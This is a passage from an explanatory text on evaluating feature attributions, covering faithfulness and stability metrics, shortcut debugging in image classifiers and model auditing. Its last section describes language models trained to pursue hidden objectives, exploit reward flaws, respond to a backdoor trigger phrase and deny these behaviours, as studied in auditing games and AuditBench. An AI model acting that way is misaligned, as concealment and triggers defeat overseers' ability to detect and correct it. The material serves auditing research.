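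where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ assesses each comparison ω, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining them. In infidelity, for example, the squared gap is the assessment and the average is the combining rule. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form and sorted them into three groups.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that supports the claim | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attributions predict changes in the output | Alter some of the features | Predicted and actual changes match | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
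| The output depends on the top features | Remove or alter them | The output moves | Comprehensiveness and two relatives |
| The top features are enough to produce the output | Keep them and remove or alter the rest | The output stays close to the original | Sufficiency and two relatives |

Tests from different groups can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, another lender gives applicants a total of 10 risk points for a missed payment, a past default or both, and 4 more for debts above 20,000 dollars. It refuses anyone with 12 points or more. One applicant has a missed payment, a default and debts above 20,000 dollars, so she gets 14 points and is refused. One explanation of her refusal names the missed payment, and another names the debt.

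| Explanation | Points lost when the named feature is removed (more is better) | Points lost when only the named feature remains (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 4 |
| Debt | 4 | 10 |

The debt explanation does better on the comprehensiveness test, and the missed-payment explanation does better on the sufficiency test. The applicant should use comprehensiveness, because paying down her debt would leave her with 10 points and get her the loan, whereas clearing the missed payment would achieve nothing while the default remains. An analyst who wants to know which entry adds more risk on its own should use sufficiency. An auditor should remove features in groups as well as one at a time, because removing them only one at a time would lead to the wrong conclusion that neither the missed payment nor the default affects the score.

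The combining rule can hide errors too. Faithfulness correlation replaces random, equal-sized groups of features and correlates the drop in the model's score with the sum of each group's attributions. Adding 5 to every attribution raises every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged, so an explanation could have a perfect correlation and still give an attribution of 5 to a feature that the model ignores. This test can support a claim about which groups of features matter more, but not about whether the model uses a particular feature. Averages can also conceal a rare but serious error, so an auditor may prefer to report the worst comparison.

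Real explanations produce similar disagreements. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that measures of faithfulness disagreed about which explanations of tabular classifiers were most faithful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 internal features of a language model by changing each feature and recording the effect. For a linear classifier that used these features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26, but their sign had almost no relation to the direction of the effects (−0.05). The classifier's own weights did much better on direction (0.41). SHAP could therefore help someone choose which features to examine first, but not whether to increase or decrease them.

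Shanklin and colleagues choose between conflicting tests by considering the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. These considerations do not always settle the choice. In their case study of credit refusal notices, the considerations supported a particular kind of reference applicant but did not determine how to treat factors that act jointly.

### The main experiment

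Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested whether different tasks call for different properties. They constructed attributions with specific properties instead of comparing existing methods such as LIME and SHAP. The faithful ones reproduced the model's output near the input as closely as possible. The robust ones were identical for every input, which made them perfectly stable, and were otherwise as faithful as possible. The sparse ones scored only two features, and a fourth kind was both sparse and robust.

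The experiment used three tasks. In the forbidden-feature task, people decided whether a particular feature had influenced a decision. In the what-if task, they judged whether the output would rise or fall after a change to one feature. In the forward simulation task, they predicted the output.

Nofshin and colleagues first ran the study on simulated users, which were decision trees at most two questions deep that learned each task from ten worked examples. One version could use all the attributions and the other only the two largest. Of the 18 combinations of task, artificial model and simulated user, ten showed clear differences between the explanations. They chose four of these ten to test on people: one for each task, plus a version of forward simulation under time pressure.

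Of the 287 people recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks. The participants treated imaginary aliens, so that they could not rely on medical knowledge, and the attributions appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Each person saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 questions.

Among all participants, faithful explanations beat each of the other three kinds for spotting the forbidden feature. In the what-if task, the simulated users had done best with robust explanations. Among all participants, robust explanations beat only the sparse ones, but in the better-performing half they beat all three alternatives. Forward simulation required the most mental arithmetic and gave noisier results. Of the 17 differences seen in the simulated users, 7 also appeared among all participants and 13 appeared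 in the better-performing half. No difference was significant in the opposite direction.

The design of the artificial model explains the forbidden-feature result. The model used different weights in different regions, and the forbidden feature often had a small effect. Faithful attributions preserved these small scores, but sparse ones often rounded them to zero. Robust attributions gave the feature the same score whether or not the model had used it. One participant with sparse explanations noticed that the researcher rated the forbidden trait at 0 even in the examples that broke the rule.

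The what-if result is harder to interpret, because the robust explanation may have been the more faithful one for the question people had to answer. The artificial model was a sum of straight trends with ripples, much like the one-feature function with the sine term. Each feature *x* contributed

$$5\sin(20x)+wx,$$

with a trend weight *w* of 20 or −20 for the strongest features. Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness within a radius of 0.05, where the ripple dominates. By that measure, the faithful explanation had an error of 3.3 and the robust one 23.7. But in the sample question that they show, a feature with a weight of 20 falls by 15 units. The trend then lowers the output by 300, and the ripple can alter that by at most 10. The trend weights are bound to give the right direction, and in this task the robust explanation consisted of exactly those weights.

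The experiment therefore does not show that people need stability more than faithfulness when they ask what would happen after a change, because the "faithful" explanation described much smaller changes than the question asked about. Tadesse and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to support a general preference for robustness over faithfulness in counterfactual reasoning. Someone who followed that rule could give an applicant considering a small change a stable list that might point in the wrong direction.

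In the what-if task, some participants who were given robust explanations did well without using them, by working out the rule from the training examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that a list that never changed was easier to ignore. Part of the advantage of robust explanations may therefore have come from freeing people's attention.

The study's design limits how far either result extends. Conditions had a median of 10 people (range 7 to 13), so the better half of a condition was about five people. Splitting people by their scores also makes the usual p-values too small, because the scores within each group vary less than independent samples would. In practice, a lender cannot know in advance which applicants will be in the better half. Even the full sample included only people who understood the format, because the 131 recruits who failed the comprehension checks were excluded.

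The researchers also used the simulated users' answers to select the 30 test questions. The simulated users had answered ten of these correctly with the predicted best explanation, and including them favours the predicted effect. The researchers balanced these with ten that the simulated users had answered wrongly with that explanation and ten on which the kind of explanation had made no difference. A more important limit is that they built the artificial models to make the properties conflict and used only combinations that had shown a difference. The study can show that a conflict affects people's performance, but it does not estimate how often real models produce one.

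### What later studies add

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how unfaithful an explanation can become before it stops helping people. They showed 200 people curves in which a hidden peak or valley determined a simulated AI's decision. The explanation was a heat map, which the researchers positioned to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the region that mattered. After 20 practice trials, participants predicted the AI's decisions on new curves, where guessing would be right half the time.

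| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Most of the benefit was gone by the time overlap with the known region fell to 70 per cent, and nobody in the two lowest groups got more than three quarters of the answers right. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive (95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7), so a team that smooths its attributions can't assume that a small loss of faithfulness is harmless. However, these overlap percentages have no direct equivalent in infidelity scores.

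Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they estimated would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. On the same assumptions, the difference would have to be about 19 points for groups of ten to have the same chance of detecting it. Some of the effects that Nofshin and colleagues failed to confirm among all participants may therefore be real but smaller than about 19 points.

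People can predict a model's decisions without understanding them. Even with fully correct heat maps, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern that determined the AI's decisions, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. The format of an explanation can also affect how much people rely on the AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. People relied on the AI more when these explanations gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but single values had no significant effect. The advantage of ranges disappeared when key features were hidden. Greater reliance helps only when the AI is right, so this result does not show that ranges led to better decisions.

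### What people ask for

An easier way to choose a property is to ask users what they want. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience. Respondents rated the importance of 12 properties in several contexts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for faithfulness and input stability.

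| Context | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.97 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| Making a decision with AI support | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Assessing what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 4.27 |

Faithfulness was the clear first choice for auditing, which agrees with the forbidden-feature experiment. For improving a model, faithfulness and stability were the top two. But respondents rated each property separately and could give full marks to both, so the survey does not measure how much of one they would give up for the other. It also defined faithfulness as being truthful to how the AI gives recommendations, without specifying a size of change, which probably determined the result of the what-if experiment. Liao and colleagues caution that opinions may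 not match the actual effects on people's perceptions and behaviour.

People may also want a property for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators rated the importance of consistent explanations at 3.66 out of 5 for a private tutor, 4.53 for a middle-school teacher and 4.8 for a school principal. Their trust in models fell as the models' explanations diverged, but it did not fall when the same explanations came from human teaching assistants. The divergence was equally informative in both cases, so the demand for stability depended partly on who gave the explanation.

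Users are also unlikely to notice when an explanation is unfaithful, since they seldom know what the model did. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier research that found a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they performed with it. Users could therefore rate a misleading but consistent list highly in a satisfaction survey.

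Preferences still help a team decide which explanations to try. To choose among those explanations, the team can reuse the cases on which it measured infidelity. It gives each explanation to a different group of intended users, asks them to predict how the output changed, and counts missed causes and false ones separately.

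## Debugging a model with attributions

A developer looking for a bug can test an explanation before relying on it. Suppose an attribution suggests that a chest X-ray classifier relies on the tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. She can check this by covering the tag and seeing whether the predictions change. If they don't, she has lost perhaps an hour. But if the attribution wrongly leaves the tag out, she may never think to test it and may send hospitals a faulty model. If missing a cause does 50 times as much harm as wasting an experiment, she should test any feature with more than a 2 per cent chance of being a cause.

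She therefore needs faithfulness first, and smoothing can remove the evidence she is looking for. If the ripple in the earlier one-feature function is an accident of training, she can see the fault in the exact gradient of −4 but not in the smoothed value of 0.78, which is what she would expect from a sound model. An attribution that jumps between similar inputs is worth investigating once she has rerun the explainer to rule out sampling noise.

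### The procedure

1. Collect cases that the model gets wrong, along with similar cases that it gets right.
2. Compute attributions without smoothing, for the class that the model predicted.
3. Group the cases by attribution and look for a feature that a group shares.
4. Ablate that feature, then ablate a random part of the input of equal size as a control.
5. Repair the data or the model.
6. Retest on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

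In an invented example, a pneumonia classifier is right on 92 per cent of 1,600 test X-rays. One hospital treats the sickest patients and prints a tag on its images, so the tag is much more common among patients with pneumonia.

| Patients | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| Healthy, tag | 100 | 43 | 43% |
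| Healthy, no tag | 700 | 693 | 99% |

The developer can't draw up this table, because nobody has recorded which images carry the tag. She has only a list of 128 errors. In 57 of them, a healthy patient's image carries the tag, and the attributions highlight that corner. In another 57, a patient has pneumonia but the image has no tag, so a heat map has nothing to highlight in the corner. The first step includes correct predictions because attributions for the 693 correctly classified pneumonia images with a tag would highlight the corner too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a different method, which links a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. It revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attributions did not.

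Covering the tag cuts accuracy from 92 to 71 per cent, while covering a random patch of equal size cuts it only to 90 per cent. The random patch is a control for the effect of the grey box itself, which may cause errors because pictures with grey boxes are unlike the training images. Here the box accounts for about 2 of the 21 points. With 1,600 images, the standard error of the remaining 19-point difference is about 1.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

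Accuracy falls in this way only if the test images still contain the correlation. If half of each group carried the tag, the model would score 71 per cent both before and after the developer covered the tags, because covering them would remove as many errors among healthy patients as it added among sick ones. She should therefore count changed predictions as well as measure lost accuracy.

She can also run the experiment in reverse. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious score for this. Among inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, the score is the share that switch to that class when the cue is added. In the example, the model calls 750 untagged images healthy. If a pasted tag affects the model as a printed one does, 448 of them switch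 to pneumonia, a score of about 0.6. Adebayo and colleagues classed models above 0.85 as reliant on the cue and models below 0.1 as normal. Those thresholds suited an experiment that needed clear cases, but a developer would be unwise to release a model that scored 0.6.

Neither experiment shows that relying on a feature is a fault, since covering the lungs would also lower accuracy. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the feature is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

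To repair the model, the developer crops the tags out of the training images and retrains it. She then retests it on the original images and on a set with tags pasted at random.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 92% | 89% |
| Tags assigned at random | 71% | 88% |
| Pneumonia without a tag | 43% | 87% |

Only the second and third rows can show whether the repair worked. The repaired model does worse in the first row, but that row uses the original images, where reading the tag still helps. Attributions are most useful for features that nobody has thought to record. If the hospital had recorded which images carried tags, she could have found the fault by counting errors on tagged and untagged images.

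### Early tests of attribution methods

Developers once judged heat maps largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on appearance. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A method that describes what a model has learned should give very different maps in each comparison.

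The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the model's weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so those methods passed the test.

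With integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after several more blocks of layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a reference image, so the image's own features remain visible in the attributions. A developer judging by eye could therefore have accepted the explanation even though the network's trained weights had been replaced with random ones in all of those layers.

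A method that fails the first test would do very well on retraining stability, because its maps barely depend on the model. But failing may not rule a method out for every task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed on its modified tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. Researchers still run the tests on new methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP's maps from before and after the last three layers of a network received random weights had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

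Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, moved from random networks to bugs a developer might meet. They created faults in the training data, the model and the inputs, and checked which ones the attributions revealed. They compared pairs of attribution maps using the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1.

| Bug | How they created it | What the attributions showed |
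|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | High scores for the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10 per cent of the training labels | Nearly the same maps as with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Reset the layers of a trained network | Little change for guided backpropagation and related methods |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other subjects | Maps that often looked alike, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

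The attributions therefore helped with the background but not with the wrong labels. A wrong label may not change which pixels matter, so a developer who suspects wrong labels should inspect the training examples instead.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

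| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. People rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. For the spurious background, most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. The gradient and SmoothGrad had the same median for this bug, so the study gives no evidence that people find more shortcuts with unsmoothed maps. The reasons to leave out smoothing are that it can erase parts of the map and that an experiment will follow to check what the map suggests. Participants knew what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they do not know.

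### Cues that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the tests with birds and dogs, a developer usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied this situation. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made one of three cues predict a class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared heat maps from these models with maps from normal models that ignored the cues.

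When the input contained a tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But normal models produced similar maps when they received tagged images, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61 on the same measure, so a developer could easily have blamed a tag that the model ignored. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

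On images without a tag, three of the four methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty and the normal model, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays. A developer could not use this difference, because she has no normal version of her model to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue predicts. This is sensible, but it works only if the developer already suspects a particular cue.

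They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, warning only some of them about possible spurious cues. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. The people who saw the maps were more doubtful but did not reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only people using TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a user-named concept, rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. The study tested people only with smoothed attributions, so it does not show whether plain gradients would have done better.

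*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. People also can't recognise some cues, even when a map highlights the right region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of brain scans, from which networks can identify a patient's sex although clinicians generally can't tell which features reveal it.

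### What studies of 2025 and 2026 found

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, provide the strongest recent argument for the ablation step. They trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. For the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. The third set was trained without it. They then applied five attribution methods and compared the average score inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture.

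The watermarked area received about twice the average score whether or not the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation between the first two sets of networks. When Clark and colleagues encoded dark pixels with high numbers instead of low ones, accuracy stayed about the same, but for some methods the watermark lowered the area's score instead of raising it.

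Removing the watermark revealed differences between the networks that the maps did not show. The table shows the percentage chance that a network gave a higher dog score to a random dog picture than to a random cat picture.

| Watermark in training | Test pictures with the same mix of watermarks | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 86.3 |
| Equally on both | 88.6 | 89.2 |

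Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. That may be too strong, because a network can respond to a watermark without using it as a clue. It may need to compensate for the watermark to identify the animal beneath, and a map of that response would be faithful in one sense. But either way, a developer checking whether the model relies on a shortcut would be misled if she used only the map.

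Attributions work much better when the experiment that checks them tests the same claim they are used to support. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) studied models that use hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can pick up on templates and separators instead of the patient's condition. Mu and Chen used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model labelled each feature as clinically relevant or an artefact, and the researchers subtracted the artefacts during further training.

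They scored each feature *j* by multiplying its activity by the slope of the prediction in the feature's direction, added up over the words of the note:

$$A_j(x)=\sum_t z_{t,j}\,\bigl\langle \nabla_t s(x),\,W_j\bigr\rangle .$$

Here *z* is the feature's activity at word *t*, *W* is its direction inside the model, and *s* is the model's score for death. The attribution approximates the effect of deleting the feature. On 30 notes, ranking features by attribution correlated at 0.976 with ranking them by the effect of actual deletion. Scoring the whole test set took about six minutes, whereas exact deletion would have needed a separate run of the model for each of several thousand features. A developer can therefore use the attribution to choose candidates and run exact deletion only on the most important ones. The high correlation does not validate the features' labels, however, and deleting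 a feature wrongly labelled as an artefact would still remove clinical information from the model.

#### Grouping and repair

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the whole sequence from grouping to retesting. They grouped cases with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heat map for every image, links each map to the most similar maps, and divides the resulting network into clusters. In one demonstration, half the images of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white. The maps formed two clusters, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

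The main experiments were harder. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, and in the more extreme version the misleading cue matched the label 98 per cent of the time. On microscope images of tissue, one model scored 99 per cent in validation but 55 per cent on a test set with equal numbers in every group, and 9 per cent in its worst group. Each group that broke the pattern had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Retesting needs far more images that break the pattern than an ordinary validation set is likely to contain.

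Grouping failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine dataset variants, even though Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for. Averaging all the maps can't replace grouping, because a shortcut that appears in only a few images would barely show in the average. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines how a trained model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image, and whether spatial summaries of that variation can help auditors.

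The most reliable repair, which did not need groups, alters each image just enough to reverse the model's decision and asks an expert whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine variants. On celebrity photographs in which a watermark predicted smiling, it raised that average from 51 to 80 per cent. But the expert was a second network trained on unbiased data, so a human reviewer might do worse. The repair also failed in one version of the tissue data, where the average stayed at 75 per cent and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

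#### Right for the wrong reasons

Another kind of repair trains the model to produce better-looking attributions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what the model relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, either a coloured patch, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image. Two of their methods penalised attributions that fell outside the clothing or did not match its outline. Another method, Sufficiency, added training images that showed only the clothing.

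They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing. To measure robustness, they assigned the shortcuts at random and recorded accuracy. To measure fidelity, they altered the features in order of attribution rank and checked whether the highest-ranked ones affected the output most.

| Training method | Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts | Effect on plausibility | Effect on fidelity |
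|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the attributions | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points | Mixed |
| Train on the clothing alone | 4.8 points | Modest gains | Often lower in the convolutional network |

The small accuracy gain from constraining attributions is probably a best case, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same randomised test. A developer could therefore see the heat map move from the patch to the clothing while the model went on using the patch. Changing the data was more effective, and it worked best when the shortcut occupied a separate part of the image. A tint covers the clothing too, so cutting out the background does not remove it.

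Fidelity can also fall after a successful repair. When the background matched the label in 95 per cent of training images, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. An unrepaired model can score high on fidelity because its attributions correctly highlight the shortcut. Developers should therefore want high fidelity when looking for the cause of a problem, but judge the repair by how the model behaves once the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

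### How the wrong choice wastes work

Smoothing can hide a fault by making an attribution map look sensible. In another invented case, the pneumonia classifier recognises the tag by its thin letters. SmoothGrad averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of an image, and the letters remain legible in only five. If the tag scores 0.8 in those five and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.08. The lungs are large enough to remain visible through the noise and keep a score of 0.3. The smoothed map therefore ranks the lungs first, although the tag matters more on the original image. The developer sees no problem and leaves the fault unfixed, so the model keeps missing pneumonia in patients whose images have no tag.

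The opposite mistake is to treat every change in an attribution as a discovery. If the explainer uses too few random samples, new features will keep appearing near the top of the list, and a team may spend days trying to fix each one. Ablation with a control will reject most of these features, but not all. A team that tests 20 irrelevant features, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore rerun the explainer before testing any feature, and repeat any successful ablation on new cases.

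Repairing the wrong thing can also make a model less accurate. On a medical dataset called Follicles, Delzer and Bender applied a repair that penalises sensitivity to the misleading cue. Average accuracy across groups rose from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent when the cue was labelled correctly, but fell to 68.8 per cent when the labels came from clustered heat maps.

### When a developer needs stability

Stability matters when a developer compares attributions over time. She may want to know whether version 2 of the pneumonia classifier relies on the tag more than version 1 did, or to write a regression test, which automatically checks that an old fault has not returned. She then needs to use the same test images, reference input, random seeds and amount of smoothing for both versions, because a change in any of these could look like a change in the model.

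She also needs to know how much attributions vary when nothing important has changed. She can retrain version 1 several times and record the tag's share of the attribution each time. If that share averages 4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, 5 per cent in version 2 is within normal variation, but 9 per cent would justify an ablation. Tracking one named feature works better than requiring the top five features to stay the same, since retraining alone changed much of the top five for the neural networks in the freight study.

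Smoothing is acceptable here if it makes the comparison less noisy and the tag still shows up. The regression test should also include the ablation, which measures the fault directly. To check the test, the developer can keep the old model that relied on the tag and run the test on it and on a copy with random weights. If the attributions look normal for both, they are too insensitive to the model to detect the fault in the next version.

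## Auditing a model for forbidden features and hidden objectives

A developer usually starts debugging with a list of errors, but an auditor may have none, because a model that uses a forbidden feature or pursues a hidden objective can still give answers that look right. Lee and colleagues describe a case from language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, models answered correctly even when given only one of the two sentences. They had learned shortcuts that their ordinary test scores did not reveal.

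An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses applicants' age at least knows which feature to look for, though not which applicants it affects. With a hidden objective, she knows neither what the model is pursuing nor which prompts would reveal it. The behaviour may also be rare. If it appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour appears on 5 prompts in 1,000, a sample of 100 prompts will miss it 61 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 600 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

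Missing a hidden objective is worse for an auditor than following a false lead, because the objective remains in a model that many people may use, while the false lead wastes an experiment. The auditor therefore needs faithful attributions first, even if they are noisy, which fits the result of Nofshin and colleagues' forbidden-feature experiment.

### How averaging can hide a rare trigger

Suppose a company's language model recommends the company's own products whenever a prompt contains a particular five-word phrase. An auditor who doesn't know this runs 1,000 prompts and scores how much each part of a prompt contributed to a recommendation. The phrase occurs in five prompts and scores 6.0 in each. Every prompt ends with a question mark, which scores 0.4 for some harmless reason.

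| Summary over 1,000 prompts | Trigger phrase | Question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The mean and the 99th percentile both rank the question mark far above the trigger. Only the maximum puts the trigger first. The mean is a common default, however. SHAP's beeswarm plot, according to its documentation, orders features by their mean absolute score and shows the top ten. The documentation notes that this order puts less emphasis on rare but large effects, and describes sorting by the maximum as an alternative.

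Smoothing can hide the trigger even when the auditor ranks features by their maximum score. Suppose the auditor averages attributions over many copies of each prompt, randomly deleting each word or punctuation mark half the time. All five words of the phrase survive in only 1 copy in 32, so its score falls from 6.0 to 0.19. The question mark survives in half the copies and scores 0.2, so the harmless feature now ranks first by any of the three summaries.

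Ranking by the maximum also picks out the largest errors. If the auditor scores 50,000 internal features on 1,000 prompts, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error will typically be about 5.6, almost as high as the trigger's score of 6.0. She can fix this by rerunning the explainer on the same prompts and averaging the runs. With 16 runs, the largest error falls to about 1.4, while the trigger's score stays at 6.0. Averaging over reruns is safe because the model and the prompt stay the same. Averaging over different prompts, or over altered copies of one prompt, mixes cases in which the trigger works with cases in which it can't.

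### Attributing the output of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. To attribute its output to the input tokens, the auditor chooses a number to explain, such as the gap between the scores for "approve" and "refuse". She can then take the gradient of that number with respect to each token, or delete tokens and see how the number changes. Either method can expose a trigger phrase, but only if one of her prompts contains it.

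She can also attribute the output to features inside the model, as Mu and Chen did with a sparse autoencoder. Their score depends on both a feature's activity and the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The slope matters because a feature for "regulation" may be active whenever a prompt mentions regulation, whether or not it affects the answer.

Many auditing tools report only which features are active. OpenAI's researchers compared a model before and after a problematic round of further training, and began by selecting the features whose activity differed most. This comparison requires an earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the comparison and applies attribution to the model's misaligned answers.

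### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model using techniques that included questioning it, analysing data and examining sparse-autoencoder features, and three of them found the objective.

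This showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The result also doesn't show how much the internal features contributed, because teams could combine techniques. The same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaved that way. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit the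 behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Before they were trained against confession, Sheshadri and colleagues' models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts if taught with documents and 9 per cent if taught with conversations. The stronger of the two methods of training against confession cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent.

The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

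| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many replies whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation and answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

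The three best tools use only the model's output. A second model writes varied prompts for them, and these prompts accounted for most of their advantage, since the same techniques scored only about 35 per cent when the agent wrote its own. Tools that examine the model's internals did worse, and whether they improved on conversation depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding an internal tool |
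|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
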